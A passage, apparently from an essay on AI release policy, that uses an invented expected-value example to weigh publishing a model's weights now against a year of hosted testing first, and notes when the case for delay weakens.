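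These losses grow year by year, but a developer can end them at any time by publishing. This makes waiting more valuable than a simple comparison of benefits and harms suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits of 10 units a year for five years and has a 10% chance of also causing harm of 60 units a year. Publishing now has an expected value of 50 − 0.1 × 300, or 20 units. Suppose also that a year of hosted use and testing would reveal whether the model is harmful. Waiting reduces the possible benefit from 50 units to 40, but the developer then publishes only if the model is safe, so the expected value is 0.9 × 40, or 36 units. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average. If the chance of harm were below about 4%, publishing immediately would be better.

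The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it leaves out two possibilities. A year of testing may leave the developer almost as uncertain as before. Another company may also publish an equally capable model in the meantime, in which case the harm would happen anyway and the first developer would have withheld the benefits for nothing. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a model is clearly better than anything people can already download, and weak when several models of the same ability are already available.
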